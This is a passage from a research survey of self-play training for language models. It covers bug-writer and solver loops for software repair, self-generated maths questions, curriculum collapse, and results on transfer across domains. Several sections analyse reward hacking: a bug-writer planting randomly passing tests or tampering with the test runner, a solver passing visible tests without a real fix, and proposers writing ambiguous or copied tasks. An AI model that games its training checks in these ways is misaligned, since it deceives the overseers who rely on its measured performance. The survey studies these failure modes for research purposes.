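5. The solver receives the broken project and the test changes it must satisfy, and typically makes eight separate attempts at a repair.
6. The system restores the original test files and runs them. An attempt earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

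A valid bug must break enough of the tests that passed on the original code, and weakening the tests must make some of those failures disappear. The bug must also change a minimum number of files, and each changed file must contribute to the failures. To check this, the system restores each changed file on its own, leaving the others broken, and reruns the original tests. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the bug. This prevents the bug-writer from breaking one file and padding the exercise with harmless edits to others. The check is a little too strict, because if two broken files each cause the same failures, restoring either one alone fixes nothing.

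The system also restores the test files so that the solver cannot pass by editing the tests, and it erases the project's history so that the solver cannot look up the original code.

A failed repair leaves the project broken in a new way, and the solver may be given that broken version as a new exercise. Wei and colleagues call the resulting bugs higher-order bugs. They add variety because repairing deleted code mostly means rebuilding missing pieces, whereas a failed repair contains the kind of mistake the model makes when trying to write correct code. The system reuses failures only once, since further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

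### What the bug-writer earns

The bug-writer's reward is:

- −1 for an invalid bug
- −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repairs
- 1 − 1.8 × solve rate for any other valid bug

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the reward is 1 − 1.8 × 1/8 = 0.775. If half succeed, it is 0.1, and if more than 5/9 succeed, it is negative.

For valid bugs, the reward is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The average reward therefore still peaks at a solve rate of about 26%, where it equals 0.37. A valid bug of useless difficulty still earns slightly more than an invalid one, so the bug-writer has a reason to get the format right.

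### Results on real issues

Wei and colleagues tested the model on two sets of real software issues, the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public ones in the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Each issue describes a problem in plain language, and the model solves it if its change passes the tests. Self-play raised the share of issues solved by 10.4 percentage points on Verified and 7.8 on Pro, or about 52 and 57 more issues. Training ran for 150 steps, and a standard run used 512 GPUs.

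They also trained the same starting model, in the same software environments and with the same settings, on issues and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than this baseline on both benchmarks throughout training. Absolute Zero did not include such a closely matched comparison. The result is more impressive because the baseline was trained on plain-language issues like those in the benchmarks, and the self-play model was not.

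The size of the lead is less certain than the gain over the starting model. Wei and colleagues estimate a standard error of about 2 points for comparisons on Verified. Staying ahead throughout training is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the measurements come from successive versions of the same model and so aren't independent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the tasks. Self-play can produce many different bugs from one repository, while the supply of human issues is fixed, so part of the advantage may come from variety.

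### How far the skill carries

In training, the solver could read the tests it had to satisfy, whereas in the benchmarks it had to work out what the code should do from a description alone. This is near transfer, because the tools, the surrounding instructions and the required output (a change to a repository) were the same in both.

Wei and colleagues report no tests outside software. An earlier 2025 paper, *SWE-RL*, reported such tests for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that practised on records of human software development. The model improved in areas including mathematics and general language understanding, so software practice can carry over to other fields. Because those records came from people, the result does not show whether practising on self-written bugs has the same effect.

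*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) both reran Self-play SWE-RL on smaller models. They also included a test somewhat further from the bug-repair training, Terminal-Bench, in which an agent carries out varied tasks by typing commands.

| Rerun | SWE-Bench Pro, before and after | Terminal-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 27.7 → 29.1 | 11.0 → 13.1 |
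| Xiao and colleagues, 9 billion parameters | 17.2 → 20.7 | 10.1 → 12.4 |

The smaller gains are unsurprising, given that Liang and colleagues started from only 101 source issues and Xiao and colleagues used only eight GPUs. In the first rerun, 0.5 points of the gain on Pro came from imitating a stronger model before self-play began.

The Terminal-Bench gains are too small to establish much. In the first rerun, scores varied by about 2 points between repeated evaluations, as much as the gain itself. In the second, the model solved eleven of 89 tasks, up from nine. Liang and colleagues also developed their own version, in which a stronger model demonstrates repairs that the solver cannot find. When they increased its source issues from 101 to 1,000, the score rose from 32.0 to 33.3 on Pro but fell from 17.5 to 16.1 on Terminal-Bench. That drop may be noise, but there is no sign that the extra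 software practice helped with other kinds of tasks.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Wei and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured performance on both benchmarks combined. Training only the bug-writer lowered performance. Training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, worked worse than training both.

The solver-only run resembles a test proposed earlier, in which one learner gets the tasks that another generated. Its weaker result suggests that fresh bugs from the current model are better for training than a fixed set. Another possible explanation, which Wei and colleagues also mention, is that planting bugs may itself be useful practice, because the model must read unfamiliar code and find out which tests depend on it. Training on bug-writing alone harmed performance, so this practice cannot explain the whole benefit, but it might help when combined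 with repair.

Basing the bug-writer's reward on how often its bugs were solved added almost nothing. A bug-writer that earned +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one did nearly as well as one with the full reward. Training the proposer also had little effect in Absolute Zero. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the bug-writer little information about what makes a bug hard. They add that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste computing but do no harm.

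Many self-written bugs can be wasted, though. When Liang and colleagues examined 63 of them with four repair attempts each, all four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three. Group relative policy optimization learns from differences between attempts at the same bug, so 79% of the bugs gave the solver nothing to learn from. A bug-writer that reliably produced bugs of middling difficulty could have helped a lot, so the feedback probably had a weak effect because the bug-writer couldn't target that difficulty accurately.

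Human guidance about what to break made a clearer difference. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1. Asking it to delete large pieces of code worked better, and asking it to either delete code or undo past changes worked best. People wrote these instructions, and the past changes are also a record of human work.

The range of repositories may matter too. Wei and colleagues tried training on just 23 repositories from the benchmark projects, using versions older than the test issues. This did not beat training on a larger number of unrelated projects, so familiarity with the tested projects cannot explain the main result. This finding also fits their argument about outside information, but nobody has tested that argument directly by comparing training in repositories with training in a bare interpreter at equal effort.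 Xiao and colleagues ran a version of Absolute Zero that reached 44.4% on Verified, compared with 47.0% for Self-play SWE-RL, but they had also adapted it to work in repositories.

### Bugs that no programmer would write

A failing test proves that a program is broken, but not that the bug is one a person would plausibly write. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let a 7-billion-parameter model plant bugs in single Python functions using any edit, and then repair them. They then tested it on 127 programming tasks, each in four versions with bugs from different sources. The table gives the percentage repaired.

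| Training | Bugs people planted | Model errors that people edited | Errors by a Qwen model | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

During plain self-play, scores on these outside bugs rose and then fell, most of all for bugs that people had written or edited, while the solver kept getting better at repairing the bug-writer's own bugs. This is overfitting in the strict sense, but it was partial, since the self-play model in the table still repaired more human bugs than the untrained one. Choi and colleagues used separate validation tasks to choose which version of a model to test, which probably helped them avoid the versions that had declined most. When they started from a DeepSeek model instead, it repaired one fewer human bug after self-play than before.

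Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. It rewards the bug-writer for edits that resemble these bugs and mixes some of the bugs into the solver's practice. Neither change alone raised the average by more than 2 points over plain self-play, but together they added 7. Part of this gain must come from practising on the kinds of bug that appear in the test. Self-play SWE-RL gets realistic bugs more easily by reversing past changes, which sometimes brings back bugs that programmers really wrote.

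### How the bug-writer could win without teaching

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues work out how a very clever bug-writer could earn the highest possible reward. The simplest way is to use a version of the coin-toss puzzle, a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The bug-writer's reward would then average 0.37 indefinitely.

Obvious rules don't prevent this. If a test must give the same result every time, it can compute a pseudo-random result from the text of the solver's code, so that each different repair always passes or always fails. If the original code must pass, the test can check for that code and pass it. If the bug-writer may not alter the tests, it can plant a random failure in the program being tested and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver cannot find the failure. Self-play SWE-RL restores the original test files, but the bug-writer still supplies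 the script that runs them and the program that reads the results, so in principle it could add the randomness to either one.

The bug-writer can also keep the solve rate ideal without trickery. It finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers, and makes it harder whenever the solver improves. Practice then covers only a tiny part of what the designers wanted. Chaining several moderately hard tasks together has the same effect. Wei and colleagues point out that this could happen in Absolute Zero too, since the strategy needs only a task with adjustable difficulty.

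These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues think that even a superintelligent bug-writer might miss the more elaborate ones if it did not understand its own situation. Still, they conclude that designers should not run this kind of self-play to its limit, though they would in Go. They recommend using varied real code and keeping the bug-writer close to its original instructions. That advice fits poorly with their hope of reaching superintelligence through self-play. Their training became unstable and produced gibberish when they tried to scale it further, so the experiments cannot show what a much longer run would do.

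The researchers also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human writing. When they had the model write plain-language issue reports for its bugs, the reports copied the tests, made little sense and converged on identical patterns.

The solver can see the tests that will grade it, so it might also take a shortcut by writing code that passes them without fixing the bug. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but they suggest keeping some tests private. *SWE-Duel* (2026) describes an arena where agents plant bugs that no visible test catches, the solver has to find them by reading the code, and a private test confirms the repair.

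### Rewarding direction instead of difficulty

Xiao and colleagues (June 2026) make the same objection to rewarding difficulty as *CompassPlay*. A bug in real software may be hard only because it depends on an obscure detail of one library, and a solver that occasionally fixes it by luck learns nothing it can use elsewhere.

Their system, Socratic-SWE, uses a similar remedy. Training on a task shifts the billions of numbers inside a model in some direction. The system estimates this direction for each new task, and also the direction that would improve performance on 100 trusted tasks that the solver never trains on. The reward for a valid task is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

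For a small training step, the expected improvement on the trusted tasks is roughly:

improvement = step size × strength of the new task's push × strength of the trusted tasks' push × cosine

Xiao and colleagues leave out the strength of the push because long repairs produce strong pushes whether or not they are useful. Including it lowered the final score on Verified from 50.4% to 49.4%.

The system also turns records of the solver's past attempts into written notes on its weaknesses. The bug-writer reads these notes before choosing what to break. For a library that handles online logins, the notes describe how the solver confuses several values that are all stored as text, with a suggestion to plant bugs that mix them up.

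After three rounds of 12,000 tasks, Socratic-SWE had improved a 9-billion-parameter model from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17.2% to 22.9% on SWE-bench Pro. Self-play SWE-RL reached 47.0% and 20.7% with the same number of tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Socratic-SWE went from nine solved tasks to thirteen, again too few to conclude much about transfer.

To test the reward itself, Xiao and colleagues kept the rest of the system and changed only what the bug-writer earned:

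| Bug-writer's reward | Score on Verified |
|---|---|
| Higher for harder tasks | 47.4 |
| Highest at a solve rate of one half, falling in a straight line | 48.2 |
| Highest at a solve rate of one half, falling along a curve | 48.8 |
| Direction | 50.4 |
| Direction and difficulty combined | 50.6 |

The order supports their argument, but the differences are small. The direction reward beat the best difficulty reward by 1.6 points, or eight issues out of 500, which is within the noise that Wei and colleagues report for this benchmark. The notes seem to matter more. Without them, the score fell to 46.2%, slightly below Self-play SWE-RL, even with the direction reward still in place. The score was 49.8% when the 9-billion-parameter model extracted its own notes, so they don't have to come from a stronger model.

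The direction reward also makes the practice less self-directed, because the 100 trusted tasks come from an existing benchmark and determine what counts as progress. With only 20 trusted tasks, the score fell to 49.2%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well if the trusted tasks don't represent the work the model will do.

By the fifth round, Socratic-SWE had reached 52.0% on Verified and Self-play SWE-RL 48.0%, and both had nearly stopped improving. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the fixed set of repositories, which offered fewer new weaknesses to work on over time, and suggest that adding repositories might sustain the gains.

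## R-Zero and its successors: when self-written questions stop teaching

Most questions that a model could generate for its own training come with no test suite or interpreter to check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used neither. It started with two copies of one base model, one to write mathematics questions and one to answer them, and treated the second copy's most frequent answer to each question as correct. Scores on outside tests rose for up to three rounds and then fell.

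In each round, the proposer (the paper calls it the challenger) trains first, against a fixed solver. The solver answers every new question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most frequent one. The proposer earns:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| − repetition penalty

In R-Zero, the proposer's reward for a question peaks when exactly half of the solver's answers agree. A penalty is subtracted, equal to the share of the current batch whose wording closely resembles the question's, and negative totals count as zero. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver trains on the kept questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the majority answer and 0 for any other.

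In Absolute Zero, p was a true solve rate because Python computed the correct answer, but in R-Zero it measures only how consistently the solver gives the same answer.

### A shared mistake becomes the right answer

Suppose the proposer asks for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40, because the slow leg takes twice as long. A common mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 45. If six of the ten answers are 45, three are 40 and one is 50, then the majority answer is 45 and p is 0.6. The proposer earns 0.8 before any penalty, and the question passes the filter.

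If the solver's answers split the same way during training, group relative policy optimization gives each of them the following advantage:

| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with the majority's answer as truth | Advantage with the correct answer as truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | +0.82 | −0.65 |
| 40 | 3 | −1.22 | +1.53 |
| 50 | 1 | −1.22 | −0.65 |

Training therefore pushes the solver towards the wrong answer. Once nine answers in ten are 45, the filter discards the question as too easy, and nothing inside the loop can reveal the error after that.

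### One good round, then a decline

Huang, Yu and colleagues measured how often the majority answer was right by having Gemini answer 500 questions from each round. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles, as in Absolute Zero. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 on seven mathematics tests before training.

| Round | Two models: mathematics score | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
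|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The first round produced most of the gain, and the next two added only about a point. Even after the decline in round four, both versions scored higher than the untrained model. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that the single model did worse because setting and solving its own questions made it overconfident.

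The accuracy figures depend on the grader. When GPT-4o supplied the reference answers for a smaller sample, the majority answer was correct 79%, 69% and 63% of the time in the first three rounds. Accuracy fell steadily with both graders, which makes sense if the questions get harder and the solver's guesses get worse.

Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model, however, was still improving when about half its labels were wrong. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training a model only on material it generated itself also narrows it and amplifies its biases. Part of the early gain may not depend on the labels, since even random rewards have raised some models' scores.

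The gains extended beyond mathematics. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the average rose from 26.3 to 31.2 for the 4B model and from 32.0 to 34.5 for the 8B model. Absolute Zero reached almost the same general score with the 8B model (34.4) and was a point behind R-Zero in mathematics, despite practising on code.

Rewarding the proposer helped more than it did in Absolute Zero, at least for the smaller model. With questions from an untrained proposer, the 4B model scored 45.0 in mathematics, against 49.9 for the full system in the paper's main results. For the 8B model, the figures were 52.1 and 53.7. Variety in the questions also mattered, as removing the repetition penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, about twice the drop from removing the filter.

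### Questions that only look different

Curriculum collapse occurs when an agent's self-written tasks narrow until they repeat one another or the agent stops learning from them. It is easy to miss because two questions can share almost no numbers or names and still require the same steps. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) reports that an earlier paper on a method called R-Diverse named this the "diversity illusion".

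Mishra looked for it by sorting questions by subject. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, divided about 12,500 human-written competition problems into 128 clusters. The untrained model's questions fell into 89 of these clusters. After R-Zero's training, the model's questions fell into only 65, and one cluster held more than a third of them.

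Almost all the questions in that cluster were about whether one polynomial divides another. One asks for the smallest positive n such that xⁿ + xⁿ⁻¹ + … + x + 1 is divisible by x³ + x² + x + 1. The answer is 3, because the two polynomials are then identical. A solver can find it by matching the two expressions, even though the question looks like competition mathematics.

The collapse can happen very early. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, ran a close variant of R-Zero for five rounds. Between the first and second rounds, "mean difficulty" rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. Despite its name, this measure appears to be the share of the solver's answers that agree, since they compare it with the filter's upper limit of 0.7. The questions had therefore become much easier for the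 solver.

Two common measures of variety hardly changed: word overlap between questions, and the share of questions whose embeddings showed a clear difference in meaning from every question in earlier rounds. A researcher tracking only these would have missed the problem. However, an embedding-based estimate of the number of distinct kinds of question stopped growing early.

Huang, Yu and colleagues had been more positive about question difficulty. Their later solvers correctly answered about half of the questions from their own round, and they took this as a sign that the proposer was writing questions of the intended difficulty. But those questions had already passed a filter that keeps only questions the solver answers inconsistently across attempts. By the fifth round of Dineen and colleagues' 8B run, 6.4% of questions passed the filter. The solver then averaged 39.4 on six mathematics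 tests, barely above the untrained model's 38.9.

### How a proposer earns reward without teaching

A proposer that drifts into easy questions fails to earn its reward, but others earn it with questions that teach nothing. In R-Zero, the simplest way to do this is to ask an ambiguous question. For example, "A triangle has sides of 5 and 7. What is its area?" has no single answer. If half the attempts assume a right angle between the two sides and the rest give scattered answers, the proposer earns the full reward.

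Wrong labels were much more common than ambiguous questions in Dineen and colleagues' runs. Of the 510 questions that passed the filter in the last round of the 8B run, GPT-4.1-mini judged 465 well posed but agreed with the answer to only 163. This variant trained the solver on the proposer's own answers instead of majority votes, so the proposer was mostly writing sensible questions and answering them incorrectly. GPT-4.1-mini also makes mistakes, so the number of correct answers may be somewhat higher than 163.

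Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, designed a reward for open-ended tasks such as writing, where there is no majority answer to count. The proposer writes a question and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely each word of that answer becomes once the solver has read the hint:

hint score = average over the answer's words of (log-probability without the hint − log-probability with it)

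A word whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 contributes about 1.6. A high score is supposed to mean that the question was hard and the hint supplied something the solver lacked. The solver then learns to prefer the answers it gives with hints to those it gives without them.

A proposer could raise this score by padding the hint with text that changes the answer. To discourage this, Huang, Liu and colleagues subtract 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, so a hint of 1,000 characters loses 0.24. They also subtract the share of the batch that resembles the question. Neither penalty fixes a more basic weakness. The score measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether it improves it, so a short, confident and false hint could score as well as a helpful one. Their mathematical guarantee for the method applies only if answers given with hints are usually better than answers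 given without them.

The proposer can end up copying existing problems, as it did in a second set of experiments in *CompassPlay*. These experiments used Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward was higher if training on the new theorem's proof would change the solver in the same direction as training on the old proof. The easiest way to match that direction is to write the same theorem again. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

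The remedy was to multiply the reward by the share of the wording that was new:

reward = similarity of direction × (1 − overlap with the original theorem)

An exact copy then earns no reward, and the share of near-copies fell below 0.5%. In the coding version of CompassPlay, the proposer never saw the reference problems, so it could not copy them.

Other proposers make tasks trivial, such as programs that return their input unchanged in Absolute Zero or one-line bugs in software.

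### The case that closed loops must stall

Liu, Qi and colleagues think these failures have a common cause, which better rewards cannot remove. Their argument rests on a definition of what a body of data can teach. Someone who wants to describe the data as briefly as possible can first write down a model of its patterns and then list whatever the model fails to predict:

description length = length of the model + remaining surprise

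The learnable information is the length of the model in the shortest description of the data, given a learner with limited size and computing time. A million alternating zeros and ones contain very little, because "alternate" describes them completely, and so do a million coin tosses, because they have no pattern. A useful curriculum lies between these extremes.

Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's tasks contain more learnable information than the last. They propose three requirements. First, the proposer and the verifier must improve along with the solver. Second, the model must gain capacity, through more parameters or more time to reason, to absorb richer patterns. Third, the loop must seek new material from outside as its needs change, because a fixed collection of documents will eventually run out too.

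Their measurements fit parts of this. Stronger models wrote puzzles with more learnable information, and puzzles that required a whole program contained more than puzzles that required an input or an output. But as the solver's capacity grew, the learnable information in the same puzzles rose and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising instead of learning patterns. They also concede that learnable structure may be useless for the task at hand, so the measure cannot replace test scores.

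R-Zero stalled early, as the argument predicts, but that doesn't show that the model had learned everything it could teach itself. One way to test this is to make the questions more varied without adding any knowledge.

### What variety alone can do

Vocabulary dropout comes close to such a test. For each batch of questions, Dineen and colleagues blocked a different random 15% or 25% of the proposer's vocabulary, so it could not settle on one template. The mask contains no mathematics or information about the solver.

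Every measure of variety improved for both model sizes, and the estimate of learnable information rose by about 35%. The solver's scores were less consistent. The table gives the average on six mathematics tests after five rounds.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Variant of R-Zero | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| With 15% of the vocabulary forbidden | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| With 25% of the vocabulary forbidden | 36.5 | 43.8 |

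The 8B model gained 4.4 points from the stronger mask, so its loop had stalled well before useful questions ran out. About 3.7 of those points come from three competition sets with only 100 problems between them, but a further experiment supports the result. Dineen and colleagues took the last round's questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on them. It averaged 41.3 when trained on the more varied questions and 38.2 when trained on the ordinary ones.

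The stronger mask also helped the 8B model on some tasks outside mathematics. Compared with the run without a mask, it raised the model's score from 44.8 to 55.0 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 60.8 to 65.8 on medical examination questions. But it lowered the score on a test of common-sense pronoun resolution from 69.1 to 64.6, slightly below the untrained model's. Ordinary R-Zero practice had already raised the medical score from 41.2 to 60.8. Mathematics questions are unlikely to have taught the model medicine, so much of that gain probably came from eliciting knowledge it already had.

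For the 4B model, the stronger mask made the questions more varied but the solver worse. Dineen and colleagues think a small model cannot find good substitutes for so many missing words. The share of filtered questions with a correct answer also fell, from 29% to 22%. This share fell similarly for the 8B model, but so many more of its questions passed the filter that the number with correct answers doubled.

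Mishra's method, Prism, rewards variety of subject directly:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × rarity)

rarity = e^(−recent questions in this cluster / average for all clusters)

The proposer receives about twice as much reward for a question in a cluster it has not visited as for an equally suitable question in an average cluster. The number of clusters in use rose to 107, but this measure favors Prism because it uses the same clusters Prism was rewarded for visiting.

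The evidence that this improves the solver is weaker. Prism averaged 52.5 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9 for R-Zero. Mishra says the R-Zero figures come from a new run under identical conditions, but all seven match the published ones to the second decimal place. If they are the published figures, differences in setup could account for some of the gap. On MATH500, Prism led by 1.4 points, or about seven problems, but it scored below R-Zero when Mishra changed the weight on rarity from 5 to 1 or 8. Prism clearly keeps the curriculum varied, but its benefit for unseen problems is uncertain.

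The Lean experiments separate variety from usefulness more clearly. A proposer rewarded only for novelty stopped copying, but its solver proved about eight fewer theorems on average than one trained with an ordinary difficulty reward. Rewarding only the direction of training led to heavy copying but still gained about three theorems. Combining the two rewards gained about 14. These are single runs, and the differences are small for a pool of 3,323 theorems, but they don't support rewarding variety for its own sake.

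### Outside documents and reference problems

SPICE supplies the proposer with documents, which adds subject matter as well as variety. In Mishra's comparison, it averaged 50.6 on the seven mathematics tests, against R-Zero's 49.9. Its lead comes from the 2025 AIME, where it scored 19.1 and R-Zero 9.6, a difference of about three problems. R-Zero was slightly ahead on the other six tests combined. This is weak evidence that documents help a self-practice loop keep improving, though mathematics tests may be a poor measure of the benefit of reading. These are also final scores, so they do not show whether SPICE would have kept improving for longer.

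CompassPlay needs much less outside input, only the 32 reference problems that steer its proposer. It scored slightly higher on average than Absolute Zero's reward and led on all eight tests of code and mathematics. This makes it a promising way to improve performance on unseen tasks, but it has not been shown to fix stalling, since the comparison covered only 200 training steps and Absolute Zero's reward was still working.

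A more direct approach would be to measure whether a group of puzzles helps by training a copy of the solver on them and testing it. *CompassPlay* includes a reconstruction of one such method, SOAR. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, more than CompassPlay needed for 200 steps, and left the model worse at both code and mathematics than before training. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in several ways, but it does illustrate a practical difficulty. 256 puzzles shared only two to four different reward values, so the proposer got little information about any one puzzle.

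### Training the judge as well

A learned judge can score answers that no program can check, but if the judge is fixed, the solver stops learning from it once all the solver's answers score equally well. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver.

The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the system decides which is better from how each was produced, without asking the judge:

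- It prefers the solver's answer to the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering.
- It prefers an answer that the models assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task to one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with the first kind of label 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later, as the questions became hard for both models. It agreed with only 21% of the second kind in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong. That agreement rose to between 70% and 80% by the later rounds.

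The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. The open-ended tests cover writing and general requests.

| Training | Tests with checkable answers | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

G-Zero and R-Zero peaked in the second round, while J-Zero was still improving in the tenth, when the experiment ended. A version of J-Zero with a fixed judge matched the full version for three rounds and then levelled off. Of these remedies, J-Zero has the best evidence of both improving for longer and raising scores on unseen tasks. However, Chu and colleagues chose each method's stopping point by its scores on the tests themselves, which probably inflates the scores of every trained model in the table.

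Despite its name, J-Zero relies on outside knowledge. Its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model trained on a large collection of preferences between answers, which people had helped to curate. That knowledge may explain much of the result. On tests with checkable answers, J-Zero led R-Zero by 4.7 points, while a version with a fixed judge led it by 3.1. Training the judge mattered more on open-ended tests, where it contributed 4.4 points of an 8.1-point lead.

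These results support Liu, Qi and colleagues' first requirement, that the verifier must improve with the solver. They fit less well with a constant need for new outside material, because J-Zero improved for ten rounds without receiving any after the start. Perhaps the judge's original training provided enough material for those ten rounds.

*MM-Zero* (2026) is another possible exception to early stalling. It trains a model that handles both pictures and text, without outside data. An 8B version's average score rose from 50.7 to 54.1 in three rounds and to 56.6 by the fifth. R-Zero's 4B model had begun to decline by its fourth round, but five rounds are too few to tell whether MM-Zero avoids this decline or only delays it.

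## Is the skill general, and is it new? Comparisons and controls

Most of the self-practice systems described so far raised scores on at least some tasks they had not practised. The remaining questions are whether practice on tasks chosen by people would have raised scores as much, and whether the models already had the ability before practising.

### How far training on people's tasks carries

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation. The simulation tasks were like Absolute Zero's deduction and abduction puzzles, in which the model works out a program's output or input, but the programs came from an existing dataset. The study trained six copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, each on 3,000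 problems from a different domain, and a seventh on all 18,000. Results were much the same with a 32-billion-parameter model.

Scores in mathematics, programming and science generally rose even when the model had trained on something else. Scores on logic, simulation and table tasks improved little unless the model had trained on them directly. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that Qwen's earlier training already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning brings this knowledge out, while the other domains require new skill. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because Qwen's training data is not public.

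This makes Absolute Zero's gain in mathematics less surprising. Its main models also came from the Qwen2.5 family. If these models get better at mathematics after many kinds of practice, their improvement after practice on code puzzles they wrote themselves is weak evidence that the model should write the puzzles.

Training on other domains also helped mostly on easier tests. Scores changed much less on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a hard programming test. The copy that trained on all six domains matched or beat the specialists on most tests. It had seen as many problems from each domain as that domain's specialist, but six times as many in total, so the larger number of problems could also explain its scores, not just their variety.

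Another experiment, by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, is directly relevant to how a proposer should choose tasks. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on either a full collection of mathematics problems or a filtered one that kept mainly the harder problems.

| Test | After the full collection | After the harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (easy programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
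| LiveCodeBench (hard programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (easier table questions) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (harder table questions) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Practice on harder problems improved performance in mathematics but worsened it on easy tasks elsewhere. Most proposers receive no reward for problems that the solver always gets right, so a self-written curriculum may also make the solver worse at easy tasks.

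*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more distant subjects, namely law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. It compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on these knowledge-heavy tests. The researchers then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain (mathematics, code or knowledge questions). No copy improved significantly on the other two domains combined, although mathematics practice helped with code. Practice on knowledge questions helped with mathematics but made the model worse at other knowledge questions.

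Hu and colleagues conclude that the limited transfer holds across base models. In both models they compared, the gain in the practised domain was about five points larger than the change outside it. But after mathematics practice, the original model lost 1.8 points outside mathematics, while a Llama model gained 1.4.

Three of the 18 published models came from Absolute Zero, so this is one of the few tests of self-written practice on subjects such as law and medicine. The table's "other tests" combine these subjects with mathematics.

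| Absolute Zero model | Change on code tests | Change on all other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3B coder | −6.3 | +2.6 |
| 7B coder | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14B coder | +25.0 | +24.3 |

These figures are weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues reported code gains of only 4 to 5 points for the same three models. The starting models had not been trained to follow instructions, so swings of 20 or 30 points probably reflect how they responded to a different set of prompts. It is still unknown whether Absolute Zero's practice helps with legal questions.

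### When practice in one environment hurts in another

Agents that act over many steps seem to lose more of their general ability when they specialise. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one environment at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were the ALFWorld household, an online shop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a simulated science laboratory. Before this training, the model had imitated some examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives success rates.

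| Trained in | Household | Shop | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Shop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| Laboratory | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

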